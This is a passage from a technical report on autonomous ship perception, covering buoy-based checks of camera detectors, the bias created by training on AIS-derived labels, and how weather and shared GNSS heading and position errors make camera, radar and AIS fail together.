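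Charts also take time to change, so a ship may have installed every update and still lack a change that the hydrographic office already knows about. *Electronic Navigational Chart Change Classification* (Arndt, Potnis and Sorokine, 2026) describes how these offices divide changes into critical ones, which they must issue promptly, and non-critical ones, which wait for the next revision. Written rules can settle simple cases, but analysts review many of the others by hand. In a set of about 9,000 changes that no written rule covered, analysts judged 65% to be critical, and a machine-learning model agreed with them on 90% of the set.

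### When an expected buoy is missing

If the camera detector does not mark a charted buoy, it may have missed the buoy in plain view, or another vessel may be hiding it. The buoy may have drifted off station, or the authorities may have removed it since the last chart update. The ship's estimate of its position or heading may also be wrong, for example because of a satellite-positioning fault, so that the software searches the wrong part of the image.

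The table works through one such case with invented probabilities. A healthy detector misses a visible buoy 5% of the time, and one impaired by haze or a dirty lens misses it 80% of the time. Under the other three explanations, the detector never marks a buoy at the expected spot. The overall chance of seeing no buoy is then

0.93 × 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.1125

and the probability of each explanation is its share of that total. For an impaired detector, this is 0.016/0.1125, or 14%.

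The last two columns add radar. The chance of an echo at the charted position is 95% if the buoy is in view, 50% if a vessel is hiding it, 2% if it is missing, and 5% if the ship's own position or heading is wrong.

| Explanation | Before looking | Buoy not seen | Not seen, radar echo | Not seen, no echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy in view, detector healthy | 93% | 41% | 63% | 6% |
| Buoy hidden by a vessel | 2% | 18% | 14% | 24% |
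| Buoy off station or removed | 2% | 18% | 1% | 46% |
| Own position or heading wrong | 1% | 9% | 1% | 22% |
| Buoy in view, detector impaired | 2% | 14% | 22% | 2% |

If the detector draws no box around a charted buoy and there is no radar to check against, the most likely explanation is an ordinary miss. If radar shows an echo where the buoy should be, the chart and the ship's position are probably right, and the problem is more likely to be with the camera. If radar shows no echo there, the buoy has probably moved or gone, and the missing box is not evidence against the detector.

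The next buoy provides more evidence, because an impaired detector is likely to miss that one too. If radar again shows an echo and the camera detector again finds nothing, the probability that the detector is impaired rises from 22% to 79%. This assumes that nothing else, such as low sun behind the whole channel, causes both misses. If radar and camera both find the buoys, but all of them appear shifted from their charted positions in the same way, the more likely cause is an error in the ship's own estimated position or heading.

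Charted buoys can serve as test objects for a camera detector because their positions are already known. A ship passes many of them in coastal waters, and its software can record how many the detector finds at each distance and in each kind of weather, without anyone labelling the images. The test doesn't suit a detector that is given the chart positions, because its false boxes at those positions would count as successes.

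A good result on buoys is much weaker evidence that a detector will find boats. Authorities paint buoys to be conspicuous and often fit them with radar reflectors, so a detector could find every buoy in a channel and still miss an unlit wooden boat. In open water, there may be no buoys to test it on.

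## Training the camera detector with AIS labels, and what that does to independence

A camera detector needs thousands of labelled images, and drawing the boxes by hand is slow and expensive. AIS can provide labels more cheaply, because many of the ships in an image are broadcasting their positions when the camera takes it. But a detector trained this way may learn to recognise mainly the kinds of vessel that carry AIS. It would then be weak at detecting the vessels that the AIS channel also misses, even if it used no AIS data in operation.

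### From an AIS message to a label

Automatic labelling usually takes five steps:

1. Software collects the AIS messages that vessels near the camera sent around the time of each image.
2. It estimates where each vessel was when the camera took the image. If a vessel reported position p₁ at time t₁ and p₂ at time t₂, its position at time t was about

   p = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

3. It projects that position into the image, reversing the calculation that turns a pixel into a bearing and range.
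4. It matches the projected positions to candidate boxes, usually from an existing detector, and rejects poor matches.
5. It writes the label, which may say only that a vessel is there or may add its class, identity, size, heading or distance.

Because labelling happens after the voyage, the software can use AIS messages from before and after the image, whereas a ship under way has only the earlier ones. Timing errors still matter at short range. A vessel crossing at 12 knots moves 12 metres in two seconds, which at a range of 300 metres is 65 pixels in NavEYE's camera, or twice the width of a six-metre boat seen side-on. In *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, Gülsoylu and colleagues found that delays in webcam streams put the predicted positions well ahead of the ships.

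The projection can add errors of its own. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop, 2025) compared two projection methods on landmarks beside the River Elbe. A full camera model placed the landmarks within 12 pixels on average, while a simpler mapping between flat surfaces was off by about 60 pixels.

### What AIS decides in existing datasets

The risk to independence is greatest when a vessel gets a label only if it has AIS. If AIS only adds details to boxes from another source, a vessel without AIS can still have a box.

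*Automatic Fusion of Satellite Imagery and AIS data for Vessel Detection* describes a system of the riskier kind, for satellite radar images. The network learns to predict whether each sector of an image contains a ship, using labels taken from AIS data instead of made by hand.

The older camera datasets use AIS only to add details. Gülsoylu and colleagues trained their detector on hand-drawn boxes, then used AIS to add each ship's type, size, speed and direction. For the ShipSG dataset, described in *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness*, people outlined all 11,625 ships in 3,505 images from a lock in Bremerhaven. AIS supplied the position, type and length of only one ship per image, so the other 8,120 ships were labelled without AIS.

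Holst and colleagues went further towards automatic labelling with BONK-Pose, a dataset of 3,753 images in which three-dimensional boxes show the position, size and heading of vessels. A vessel gets a box only if a pretrained detector has found it and the software has matched it to AIS data. The researchers checked 500 images by hand and counted 581 relevant vessels. The software had matched 410 correctly and 24 wrongly, and had left 147 unlabelled, of which 141 had no usable AIS data. The researchers had collected only Class A messages, which left out craft with Class B equipment.

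They also offer the dataset for training ship detectors. If a detector were trained on its labels alone, any unlabelled vessel in the published images would count as background.

Cameras on ships have produced much larger datasets, but people labelled them. *Sea Situational Awareness (SeaSAw) Dataset* (Kaur, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes 1.9 million images from six vessels, in which annotators marked 14.6 million objects, some as small as five pixels. No published shipborne dataset that large appears to take its labels from AIS or radar, though companies may have private ones. The closest example is the much smaller set of training maps for the tug *Balder*, which came partly from radar.

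### How training turns an unlabelled boat into sea

Let p be the detector's confidence score for one place in an image. A common training penalty is −ln p if that place is labeled as a vessel and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't. If the detector correctly gives a fishing boat a score of 0.9 but the boat has no label, the penalty is 2.3. A score of 0.1 would reduce the penalty to 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, so it lowers the scores of real boats that lack labels.

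If a share q of all vessels with a certain appearance have labels, the average penalty for them is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The score therefore moves towards the probability that such a vessel has a label, which may be far lower than the probability that it is a vessel. With invented figures, if 95% of container ships and 10% of small wooden boats have labels, their scores will tend towards 0.95 and 0.10. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would keep the ships and discard the boats.

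This harm depends on whether the network can tell labelled from unlabelled vessels by their appearance. If vessels carried AIS at random, the network would give them all the same somewhat reduced score, and a lower threshold would recover them. But the carriage rules depend largely on size, which is visible in the image.

### An invented example with 1,000 vessels

Suppose a set of training images shows 1,000 vessels, of which 600 carry AIS. The software matches 95% of those 600, which gives 570 labels. The other 430 vessels, 400 without AIS and 30 with failed matches, get no label. Unless someone checks the images, training will treat all 430 as empty sea.

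The detector then encounters another 1,000 vessels with the same mix. It misses 5% of those with AIS and 30% of those without, while the AIS receiver picks up every vessel that carries AIS.

| | 600 vessels with AIS | 400 vessels without AIS | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the camera detector | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Missed by AIS | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 120 | 120 |

An engineer who tests the detector only on vessels with AIS will measure a miss rate of 5%. Multiplying this by the 40% of vessels that AIS misses suggests that both channels will miss 2% of vessels, or 20. They actually miss 120. Using the detector's correct overall miss rate of 15% would still give only 60, which is too low because the two channels tend to miss the same vessels.

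The labels may not explain the whole difference, since small boats are harder to detect however the network is trained. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers could train the same detector once with AIS labels and once with human labels, then test both versions on boats without AIS. Holst and colleagues did not run this experiment, but a small version could use their separate set of 1,000 hand-labelled images.

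Training on AIS labels can also make radar a weaker backup, although radar plays no part in the labelling. Many boats without AIS return weak radar echoes, so if training makes the camera detector worse at finding those boats, more of them will go undetected by both camera and radar.

### Wrong matches and discarded images

A match to the wrong AIS message does little harm if the label is only "vessel", because the box still contains a vessel. It does more harm if the label includes class, size or distance. Of the 24 wrong matches Holst and colleagues found, nine arose because the right vessel had no AIS data and the software used another vessel's instead. In two others, it matched AIS data to a false detection, so a detector trained on those labels would learn that a patch of background was a vessel.

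Match quality also varies between cameras. Gülsoylu and colleagues matched 75% of pairs correctly overall, but 85% with fixed cameras and 39% with panning ones. One fixed camera, facing a pier used by tugs and service boats, supplied more than half of the pairs. Without that camera, the overall figure would be 54%.

To avoid bad labels, dataset builders often discard doubtful cases:

- Holst and colleagues dropped images in which they could not match any vessel, which reduced 4,176 images to 3,753.
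- *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026), which uses satellite radar images, describes a manual check that kept 2,010 of 3,250 sampled vessels. Grounds for rejection included a vessel that was not where AIS placed it and an image that showed several vessels.
- *Predicting Barge Presence and Quantity on Inland Waterways using Vessel Tracking Data* (2025) required time, direction of travel and the interval between arrivals all to agree. It matched 166 of 419 camera images to AIS records.

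Discarding an image that contains an unlabelled boat is safer for training than keeping it, because keeping it can teach the detector to treat the boat as sea. But applying the same filter to the test set would remove many of the encounters in which camera and AIS disagree, which are the ones where a ship needs a backup.

Filtering can also remove images taken in bad weather. Gülsoylu and colleagues used their detector and the AIS records to find and delete images without ships. Their preprocessing also removed images with heavy fog, darkness or a lens covered in raindrops. Some of those images may have contained ships that the detector could not detect.

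The detector's confidence can also affect which labels the software keeps. Holst and colleagues add up the differences in position and width between a detection box and the AIS projection, then divide the total by the detector's confidence to get the cost of matching them. A total difference of 0.09 gives a cost of 0.1 at confidence 0.9, but 0.3 at confidence 0.3. Because the software rejects matches whose cost is above a limit, a vessel detected with low confidence needs a closer match with AIS to get a label.

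### Test scores that depend on AIS

The satellite network in *Automatic Fusion of Satellite Imagery and AIS data for Vessel Detection* reached 88% accuracy on a test set also labelled using AIS data. In such a test, detecting a ship absent from the AIS data can count as a false alarm, and missing it can count as a correct report of empty sea, so the score partly reflects how well the network repeats the gaps in AIS. The paper estimates real-world accuracy at about 86 to 90%.

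Even when people label the test images, a detector's score can depend heavily on whether the test includes vessels without AIS data. Holst and colleagues report a detection score (mean average precision) of 0.80 for the kinds of vessel they expected to transmit AIS, mainly those under way. The score fell to 0.59 when they added moored and partly hidden vessels, for which they expected no AIS data. They attribute the difficulty of these vessels to cluttered backgrounds and unusual shapes, so the drop is not evidence of bias from AIS labels.

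### Finding vessels that AIS does not show

A network can learn what ships look like in general and recognise one that isn't transmitting. In the 500 images that Holst and colleagues checked, their detector drew a box around 139 of the 141 unmatched vessels without usable AIS data. This is evidence that cameras can cover the gaps in AIS. However, the detector was trained on a general collection of photographs whose labels did not come from AIS, so the result does not show that a detector trained on AIS labels would do as well.

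The closest test of AIS-trained detection used a fibre-optic cable instead of a camera. In *Sea-Scan*, Tian, Raj and colleagues (2026) picked up the noise of passing vessels with a cable on the bed of the Irish Sea. They trained a network on 35 days of data, labelling cable sections near a vessel reporting by AIS as positive examples and 30-minute recordings with no such vessel within 10 km as noise.

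On test data, the network detected 444 of 454 vessel crossings and raised an alert in 9 of 454 noise recordings. When the researchers ran it on all 4,343 noise recordings, it flagged 42. They reviewed these by hand and found tones typical of vessel noise, so the network had apparently learned to recognise vessels even in recordings labelled as noise.

That is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show how many vessels without AIS the network missed, because nobody knew how many there were. The 97.8% detection rate covers only vessels that AIS reported. The network also flagged 2% of the noise recordings in the test set but only 1% of those in the full set, most of which was used for training. Training may have taught it to ignore some real vessels in those recordings, but with only nine test alerts, the difference could be due to chance. The analogy with cameras is also loose, because a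 small boat's engine may sound more like a large ship's than a few pixels of its hull look like a container ship.

Errors in training labels also need not coincide with AIS failures in operation. If a freighter's transponder breaks down, a detector trained on thousands of AIS-labelled freighters should still find the ship. A late AIS position that corrupted one label years earlier is unrelated to a false position broadcast today. Independence is lost mainly for vessels that seldom or never carry AIS.

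### Keeping the gaps in AIS out of the detector

The most direct remedy is to have people check the candidate boxes that the software could not match. In the BONK-Pose sample, the detector had drawn boxes around 142 of the 147 unlabelled vessels, so reviewers could have restored nearly all the missing labels without searching the images for vessels.

For large datasets, reviewers need a way to choose what to check. Jia and Xu (2024), in *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop*, rank detections in satellite radar images partly by the uncertainty

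U = 1 − (S₁ − S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the network's highest and second-highest class scores. Reviewers receive the most uncertain 10%, along with other samples chosen for variety. This works well for borderline cases, but a wooden boat that training has pushed down to a score of 0.10 looks like fairly certain sea. With scores of 0.90 for sea and 0.10 for vessel, U is only 0.2, compared with 1 for an even split. Reviewers should therefore also see some randomly chosen images, and any places where radar has a track but the detector has no box.

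Training software can also ignore doubtful regions, so that an unmatched candidate box adds no penalty and counts as neither vessel nor sea. The network still needs some examples of empty water, which could come from areas that people have checked. Without them, it could avoid all penalties by reporting vessels everywhere.

The method has to suit the kind of label error. One part of Tian and colleagues' training penalty uses only the highest-scoring 10% of moments in each period when AIS reports a vessel near the cable. This makes the network less sensitive to labels that start too early or end too late. But another part trains the network to give lower scores to recordings labelled as noise, including any that contain a vessel without AIS, so the penalty gives no similar protection against missing labels.

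Test sets need more care than training sets, because they supply the evidence for relying on the detector. The satellite dataset *xView3-SAR* (2022) combines automatic AIS matching with professional labelling of 437 images. Its validation and test sets also total 437 images, so the 554 training images probably had only automatic labels.

Human labellers can mark boats without AIS, but only if the boats are visible in the image. Matching the images to radar tracks adds some boats that labellers miss, especially at night. However, a test set made only from radar-matched vessels would make radar look like a perfect backup, because radar would have detected every vessel in it. Small boats sent out with GPS loggers avoid both limits because their positions are known whether or not any sensor detects them. Whatever the source of the labels, results should be reported separately for vessels with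 and without AIS.

Each label should also have a record of where its parts came from. A label might take its box from a pretrained detector, its class from AIS and its distance from a chart. In the 2025 maritime vision competition, for example, Kiefer and colleagues calculated the distances to buoys from the ship's satellite position and the buoys' charted positions. With such a record, anyone who later wants to check the detector's distances against the chart can see that the chart helped to train them. The record should also include the time gap between the AIS message and the image, the match score and whether a person checked the result. An engineer could then remove every label that depended on AIS, retrain the detector and measure how many more boats without AIS it finds.

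## How fog, rain, spray and waves degrade cameras and radar together

A camera detector cannot mark a boat that fog has hidden, even if its training labels were perfect. Radar can usually make up for the cameras in fog, but heavy rain and rough seas weaken both sensors, especially for detecting small boats.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter a boat's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so the boat fades towards the grey of the fog. Koschmieder's law gives the contrast that remains at a distance R:

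C = C₀ exp(−βR)

where C₀ is the boat's contrast at close range and β measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. By convention, the visibility V is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so V = 3.912/β.

When visibility is one nautical mile, an object half a mile away keeps about 14% of its contrast. Suppose a boat is 40 grey levels darker than the water behind it (an invented figure) on an ordinary camera's 256-level scale. At half a mile the difference shrinks to fewer than 6 levels, and at one mile to less than one level, so rounding to whole levels largely erases it. A ship at 18 knots covers half a mile in 100 seconds. Thin haze also reduces contrast at longer distances. With five-mile visibility, a boat three miles away has lost 90% of its contrast.

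Fog has little effect on marine radar because a typical droplet is more than a thousand times smaller than an X-band wave. Droplets that small scatter almost none of the wave's energy, and they absorb energy only in proportion to the water they contain. In an extreme case described by the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator, fog with a visibility of six metres reduces a radar's detection range from 2 miles to 1.5. The same fog reduces the range for a larger target from 10 miles to less than 4, because the loss builds up along the path. Fog with one-mile visibility contains a tiny fraction of that water, so a ship can ignore its effect on radar.

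Fog generally degrades thermal cameras less than ordinary cameras but more than radar. Most thermal cameras work at wavelengths of 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, about 15 to 25 times longer than those of visible light. They can see much farther than ordinary cameras through haze and thin fog because the droplets are smaller than those wavelengths. Dense fog often contains droplets at least as large as those wavelengths, which removes much of the advantage. Liu and colleagues credit thermal cameras with "almost all-weather" detection, which seems too generous for dense fog.

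### What detectors lose in fog

Many tests of detectors in fog use clear images to which researchers have added the fog afterwards. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the usual formula:

g = f·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βR)

where f is a pixel's clear brightness, A is the brightness of the fog and g is the result. Subtracting one pixel from another at the same distance shows that t multiplies the difference between boat and water, just as in Koschmieder's law.

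*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added synthetic fog at ten levels to video of drones. A detector trained on clear images scored 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, and most of that drop came in light to moderate fog. Training on both clear and foggy images raised the score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it lowered accuracy in clear air by 9.1%, and the detector still failed in the thickest fog.

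If camera detectors on ships behave the same way, a single "fog" setting would predict their detection probability poorly, because a slight change in visibility could reduce it from useful to negligible. A tracker that uses the wrong probability can delete good radar tracks. But the test involved drones, usually seen against the sky, and β in a rendered image corresponds to a real visibility only if the software has each pixel's distance in metres. Synthetic fog also leaves out the droplets that real fog deposits on the lens.

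Real images of bad weather are scarce even for cars. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a real-fog test set, has only 101 images. The project examines whether setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover objects that a fixed threshold misses, and how many extra false alarms this would cause. A ship could adjust its threshold in the same way, but only with enough labelled images of boats in each kind of weather.

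Comparable measurements from real fog or rain at sea are hard to find, and some dataset builders delete foggy images. The ferry milliAmpere 2 made its camera-only crossings in poor light and snow, but at 3 knots and with the other boat close by. The crossings are therefore little evidence of how far away a faster ship's detector would first find a boat in such weather.

### Radar range in calm, clear conditions

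The radar standard adopted by IMO sets minimum detection ranges, which provide a baseline for measuring the effects of rain and waves.

| Target | Height above sea | X-band (nautical miles) | S-band (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 11 | 11 |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 m | 8 | 8 |
| Small vessel with a standard radar reflector | 4 m | 5.0 | 3.7 |
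| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 m | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Ten-metre vessel without a reflector | 2 m | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Small channel marker | 1 m | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These ranges assume an antenna 15 metres above the sea, no rain, no wave echoes and no unusual air layers that bend radar waves. The radar must show the target on at least 8 of 10 antenna turns, with a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. The ten-metre vessel is assumed to have a radar cross-section of 2.5 square metres at X-band and 1.4 square metres at S-band. In these conditions, the unlit fishing boat three miles from the ferry would be just within range of both bands if it reflected as well as the ten-metre vessel.

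IMO requires manufacturers to state in the user manual how much performance falls in rain of 4 and 16 mm per hour, in sea states 2 and 5, and in combinations of these. It sets no minimum ranges for rain or waves.

### Rain

Raindrops absorb and scatter radar energy on its way to the target and back, and they also return echoes of their own, called rain clutter. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives a formula for the energy lost along the path:

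γ = k × (rain rate)^α

where γ is the loss in decibels per kilometre in one direction and the rain rate is in millimetres per hour. A loss of 3 decibels halves the energy, and 10 decibels leaves a tenth. For horizontally polarised waves, k is 0.000139 and α is 1.23 at 3 GHz. At 9.4 GHz, interpolating between ITU's values for 9 and 10 GHz gives about 0.0092 and 1.29.

The table applies the formula to a target three nautical miles away, with steady rain along the whole path. The last column shows how far away an X-band radar could detect the ten-metre vessel if attenuation were the only effect of rain and the echo weakened with the fourth power of distance.

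| Rain rate | X-band energy left | S-band energy left | X-band range, 3.4 miles when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm per hour | 87% | 99.8% | 3.3 miles |
| 16 mm per hour | 43% | 99% | 2.8 miles |
| 40 mm per hour | 6% | 97% | 2.1 miles |

The heaviest of these rain rates is rare in many places. Port Technology's *Effects of rain on performance of maritime radars*, by an engineer at the radar company Easat, reports that rain exceeds 40 mm per hour on the coast of Portugal for about one hour a year.

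Rain clutter is often a bigger problem than attenuation. The *JMR 611 Instruction Manual* (2025) from JRC, a Japanese radar manufacturer, describes a target that is clear at 10 miles in dry weather but only dimly visible at 5 miles in rain of 4 mm per hour. By the ITU's formula, attenuation alone would reduce the range only to about 9 miles, so clutter probably accounts for most of the difference.

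For drops much smaller than the radar wavelength, the echo from a given volume of rain is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. An X-band wave is about a third as long as an S-band wave, so the same rain reflects about 90 times as strongly at X-band. The target's echo arrives together with the echo from all the rain that the pulse covers at that distance. At three miles, a 0.8-microsecond pulse in a beam 1 degree wide and 25 degrees high covers several million cubic metres. The standard weather-radar formula gives the rain in that volume an X-band radar cross-section of about 4 square metres at 4 mm per hour and nearly 40 at 16 mm per hour, compared with 2.5 for the ten-metre vessel. At S-band, even with a beam twice as wide, the heavier rain has a cross-section of less than 1 square metre, compared with the vessel's 1.4.

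Radar designers can reduce rain clutter in several ways. A pulse a sixteenth as long fills a sixteenth of the volume, though it also puts less energy on the boat. Circular polarisation makes the wave's electric field rotate as it travels, and nearly round raindrops reverse the rotation, so the antenna can reject most of their echo. According to Port Technology, good antennas reduce rain clutter by about 20 decibels, a factor of 100, but slightly weaken the target's echo. That reduction would bring the heavy-rain echo in the X-band example below the boat's. How much rain degrades a particular ship's radar therefore depends on its antenna and settings as well as the weather.

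Cameras lose contrast in the same rain that degrades radar. Visibility in rain of 16 mm per hour is roughly two kilometres, or just over a nautical mile, by an estimate based on typical raindrop sizes. Thermal cameras help little, because raindrops are far larger than both visible and thermal wavelengths and block both about equally. Rain can also cool a boat's surfaces towards sea temperature, which reduces their thermal contrast with the water.

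### Water on the lens

Rain and spray also leave drops on the camera's window. A drop 4 mm across on a window 50 mm in front of the lens (invented figures) could blur an area about 126 pixels wide in NavEYE's camera. A ten-metre boat seen side-on from one mile away is only eight or nine pixels long in the same image.

A drop of water on the lens is particularly dangerous because it can keep hiding a vessel on a collision course. Such a vessel stays on a nearly constant bearing, so if the ship holds its heading, the vessel stays in the same part of the image, apart from movement caused by pitch and roll. Processing more images per second will not reveal it. Dried spray leaves a film of salt that can scatter sunlight across the whole image.

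A thermal camera beside the visible-light one will probably collect drops from the same wave, and water is almost opaque at thermal wavelengths. Wipers, washers, heated windows and a second camera in a sheltered place elsewhere on the ship all help. Radar antennas do not have this problem, but radar is a weaker backup in these conditions because the wind that throws spray onto the lens also raises waves that clutter the radar picture.

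The usual way of making synthetic rain does not test for this fault. The formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues adds a layer of rain streaks to a clear image but leaves out drops on the lens and the contrast lost between camera and boat, although developers can add fog separately.

### Small boats in sea clutter

Waves return radar echoes too. The radar receives this sea clutter from the whole patch of water that a pulse covers, together with the echo from any boat there. The patch has an area of about

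R × beam width in radians × cτ/2

where c is the speed of light and τ is the length of the pulse. With a 1-degree beam and a pulse of 0.1 millionths of a second, it covers 340 square metres at 0.7 nautical miles. Clutter is usually strongest close to the ship, where the radar looks down on the waves more steeply. A higher antenna normally increases detection range, but Raymarine's *Sea state* says that it may make performance worse in clutter.

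To keep wave echoes off the screen, radars reduce their sensitivity at short range or raise the detection threshold where the surrounding echoes are strong. Both methods also remove boats with weak echoes. JRC's *Quick Operation Guide* (2021) tells users not to increase suppression until all nearby clutter disappears, because vessels and dangerous objects would disappear with it.

A textbook model shows how fast detection falls as the threshold rises. If both the boat's echo and the clutter fluctuate randomly, the chance of detecting the boat in a single look is

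P = q^(1/(1 + S))

where q is the false-alarm probability and S is the average strength of the boat's echo divided by that of the clutter. With q at IMO's one in 10,000, a detection probability of 80% needs an S of about 40. If the clutter becomes five times stronger, the probability drops to 36%, and if it becomes ten times stronger, to 16%, though the boat's echo has not changed. Averaging several pulses improves these figures. Real sea clutter makes them worse, because breaking waves produce occasional echoes far stronger than the model assumes.

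Lowering the threshold instead causes more false alarms. The shore radar in *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* divided each scan of the Trondheim Fjord into 2,048 range steps and 720 bearing steps, or nearly 1.5 million cells. If each cell had a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, the radar would produce almost 150 false alarms per scan. A high threshold, however, tends to discard targets like a test vessel in that trial, held in March 2025, which was a 4.7-metre boat with a low hull made of material that reflects radar poorly.

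JRC's JMR 611 manual gives the probability of detecting targets of different sizes at 0.7 nautical miles. It associates sea state 3 with winds of 12 to 16 knots and waves of 1.2 metres, and sea state 5 with waves of 3 metres.

| Radar cross-section | Sea state 1–2 | Sea state 2–3 | Sea state 3–4 | Sea state 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 50–80% | 50% or less | no figure | no figure |
| 5 m² | 80% | 50–80% | 50% or less | no figure |
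| 10 m² | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50–80% |

The IMO's ten-metre vessel has a radar cross-section of 2.5 square metres, which puts it between the first two rows. In calm water, a radar must detect it at 3.4 miles on 8 out of 10 antenna rotations. In sea state 3–4, according to JRC's figures, a radar has at most a 50% chance of detecting even a target twice as reflective at 0.7 miles. A ship at 18 knots covers that distance in 2 minutes 20 seconds.

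These are a manufacturer's round figures and are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. JRC prints the same X-band table in the manual for another radar, the JMA-5204, so the numbers probably describe X-band sets in general. That manual also covers S-band, but at a shorter distance of 0.4 miles, where a target of 1 square metre has an 80% chance of detection in sea state 3–4 and a 50–80% chance in sea state 4–5. S-band may therefore detect targets better in waves, but the different distances prevent a direct comparison.

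Some radars also use the Doppler effect, the change in frequency as a target moves towards or away from the antenna. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022) explains that this can separate a small boat from the waves only if their frequency shifts do not overlap. A speedboat heading for the ship should stand out, but a stopped fishing boat bobbing on the swell may have the same shift as the water around it.

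### Hidden by waves, and blurred by motion

A large wave can hide a boat from every sensor that needs a line of sight. In an invented example, waves are 3 metres high and 100 metres apart, and a boat in a trough rises 2 metres above the water. From three miles away, the line of sight from a radar antenna 15 metres above the sea is almost horizontal, so the crest in front of the boat hides it completely. The top of the boat is visible over the crest only within about 725 metres of the antenna, or about 600 metres of a camera mounted 12.5 metres up. In calm water, by the horizon formula in the JRC manual, the Earth's curvature would not hide a 2-metre object from the same antenna until it was almost 12 nautical miles away.

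A wave trough hides a small boat from camera and radar at nearly the same moment, so their misses have a common cause. The boat reappears when it rises on the next crest. A camera taking several images a second has a good chance of capturing it there, but a radar that turns once every few seconds may sweep past while the boat is in a trough. A tracker that deletes tracks after a few radar turns without a detection will therefore tend to lose small boats in a swell.

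The ship's own motion affects cameras more than radar. IMO requires that rolling or pitching of up to 10 degrees not substantially reduce radar detection, and the tall radar beam helps by keeping the sea within it. A camera image can blur if the ship moves during the exposure. If the ship pitches at 5 degrees per second during a night exposure of 1/25 second (invented figures), the image moves 0.2 degrees, or more than 5 pixels in NavEYE's camera. This would smear a distant boat's hull into the dark water above and below it.

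Waves can also make the camera and radar both detect an object that is not there. A breaking crest appears as a white patch in the image and may return a strong radar echo from the same spot, so the association step can pair the two and strengthen a false track. Each crest soon collapses, but others keep forming. If the ship's operator raises the thresholds of the camera detector and the radar in response, both become more likely to miss the same small boat.

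### Which channels each kind of weather leaves

The table compares the channels in each condition. Its entries for waves refer to a small boat without a radar reflector. The AIS column applies only to vessels that are transmitting.

| Condition | Visible-light camera | Thermal camera | X-band radar | S-band radar | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, one-mile visibility | Little contrast beyond half a mile | Better in thin fog, little better in dense fog | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected | Unaffected |
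| Rain, 4 mm per hour | Some loss of contrast | Some loss of contrast | Clutter can hide small boats | Slightly affected | Almost unaffected |
| Rain, 16 mm per hour | Little contrast beyond half a mile | About as bad as visible light | Strong clutter and some attenuation | Some clutter, little attenuation | Almost unaffected |
| Drops or salt on the lens | Part or all of the view lost | Part or all of the view lost | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
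| Sea state 3–4 | Whitecaps, some spray and blur | Some spray and blur | Often misses the boat, even within a mile | Probably better than X-band | Almost unaffected |
| Sea state 5 or more | Boat hidden in troughs, heavy spray | Boat hidden in troughs, heavy spray | Boat hidden in troughs and clutter | Boat hidden in troughs, some clutter | Mostly unaffected |

In fog, a ship can slow down and rely on radar, though radar still has its usual limits with small targets. In heavy rain or high seas, radar is least reliable for the same small boats that cameras are likely to miss, so multiplying the two sensors' fair-weather miss rates would make the ship look safer than it is. S-band radar restores much of the lost protection in rain but less in large waves.

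On a bright, windy day with ten-mile visibility, an autonomous ship's cameras and radar could both keep losing a small boat among the waves. The ship would still meet an operating limit based only on visibility. A safer limit would also account for rain rate, sea state and the smallest boat the ship must be able to detect.

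## Shared position, heading and time data as a cause of joint failure

To compare a camera box with a radar echo, an AIS report or a charted buoy, software needs the ship's own position, heading, tilt and time. Like weather, an error in this own-ship data can affect several channels at once, putting objects in the wrong place even when every sensor is working properly.

### What depends on what

A dependency graph has an arrow from each source of data to everything that uses it. On a typical ship, the main arrows are these:

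- The ship's satellite receiver supplies its position on the chart, and therefore the direction in which the software expects each charted object and each AIS target.
- Satellite receivers on other ships supply the positions in their AIS reports.
- Satellite time often sets the clock that stamps images, radar scans and AIS messages.
- Satellite speed and latitude correct the gyrocompass.
- The compass heading turns camera and radar bearings into true bearings.
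- The channels may also share a power supply, a network, a computer and a mast.

The European Space Agency confirms that AIS, ships' clocks and gyrocompasses use satellite navigation data. Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* summarises a report by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, which found that many ships' radars, radios and clocks depend on satellite signals unnecessarily. Some ships have a satellite compass, which calculates heading from the signals at two or more antennas, so jamming can remove both position and heading.

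The link to the gyrocompass is easy to overlook. A gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation, and the ship's own northward or southward movement disturbs it. For a ship heading north at v knots at latitude φ, the uncorrected error ε is given by

tan ε = v / (900 cos φ)

where 900 knots is roughly the speed at which the Earth's rotation carries a point on the equator. At 18 knots and 55 degrees north, the latitude of the Danish island of Bornholm, the error is 2.0 degrees. In the gCaptain forum thread *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, a mariner recalls errors of typically less than 2 degrees after the loss of satellite data. If the compass keeps its last correction instead of losing it, the error appears only when the ship changes course or speed.

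### A heading error of 2 degrees

A 2-degree heading error shifts the calculated position of an object sideways by about 65 metres at one nautical mile and 194 metres at three nautical miles. The error shifts camera and radar bearings together, so comparing the two cannot reveal it, but comparing either with AIS or the chart can.

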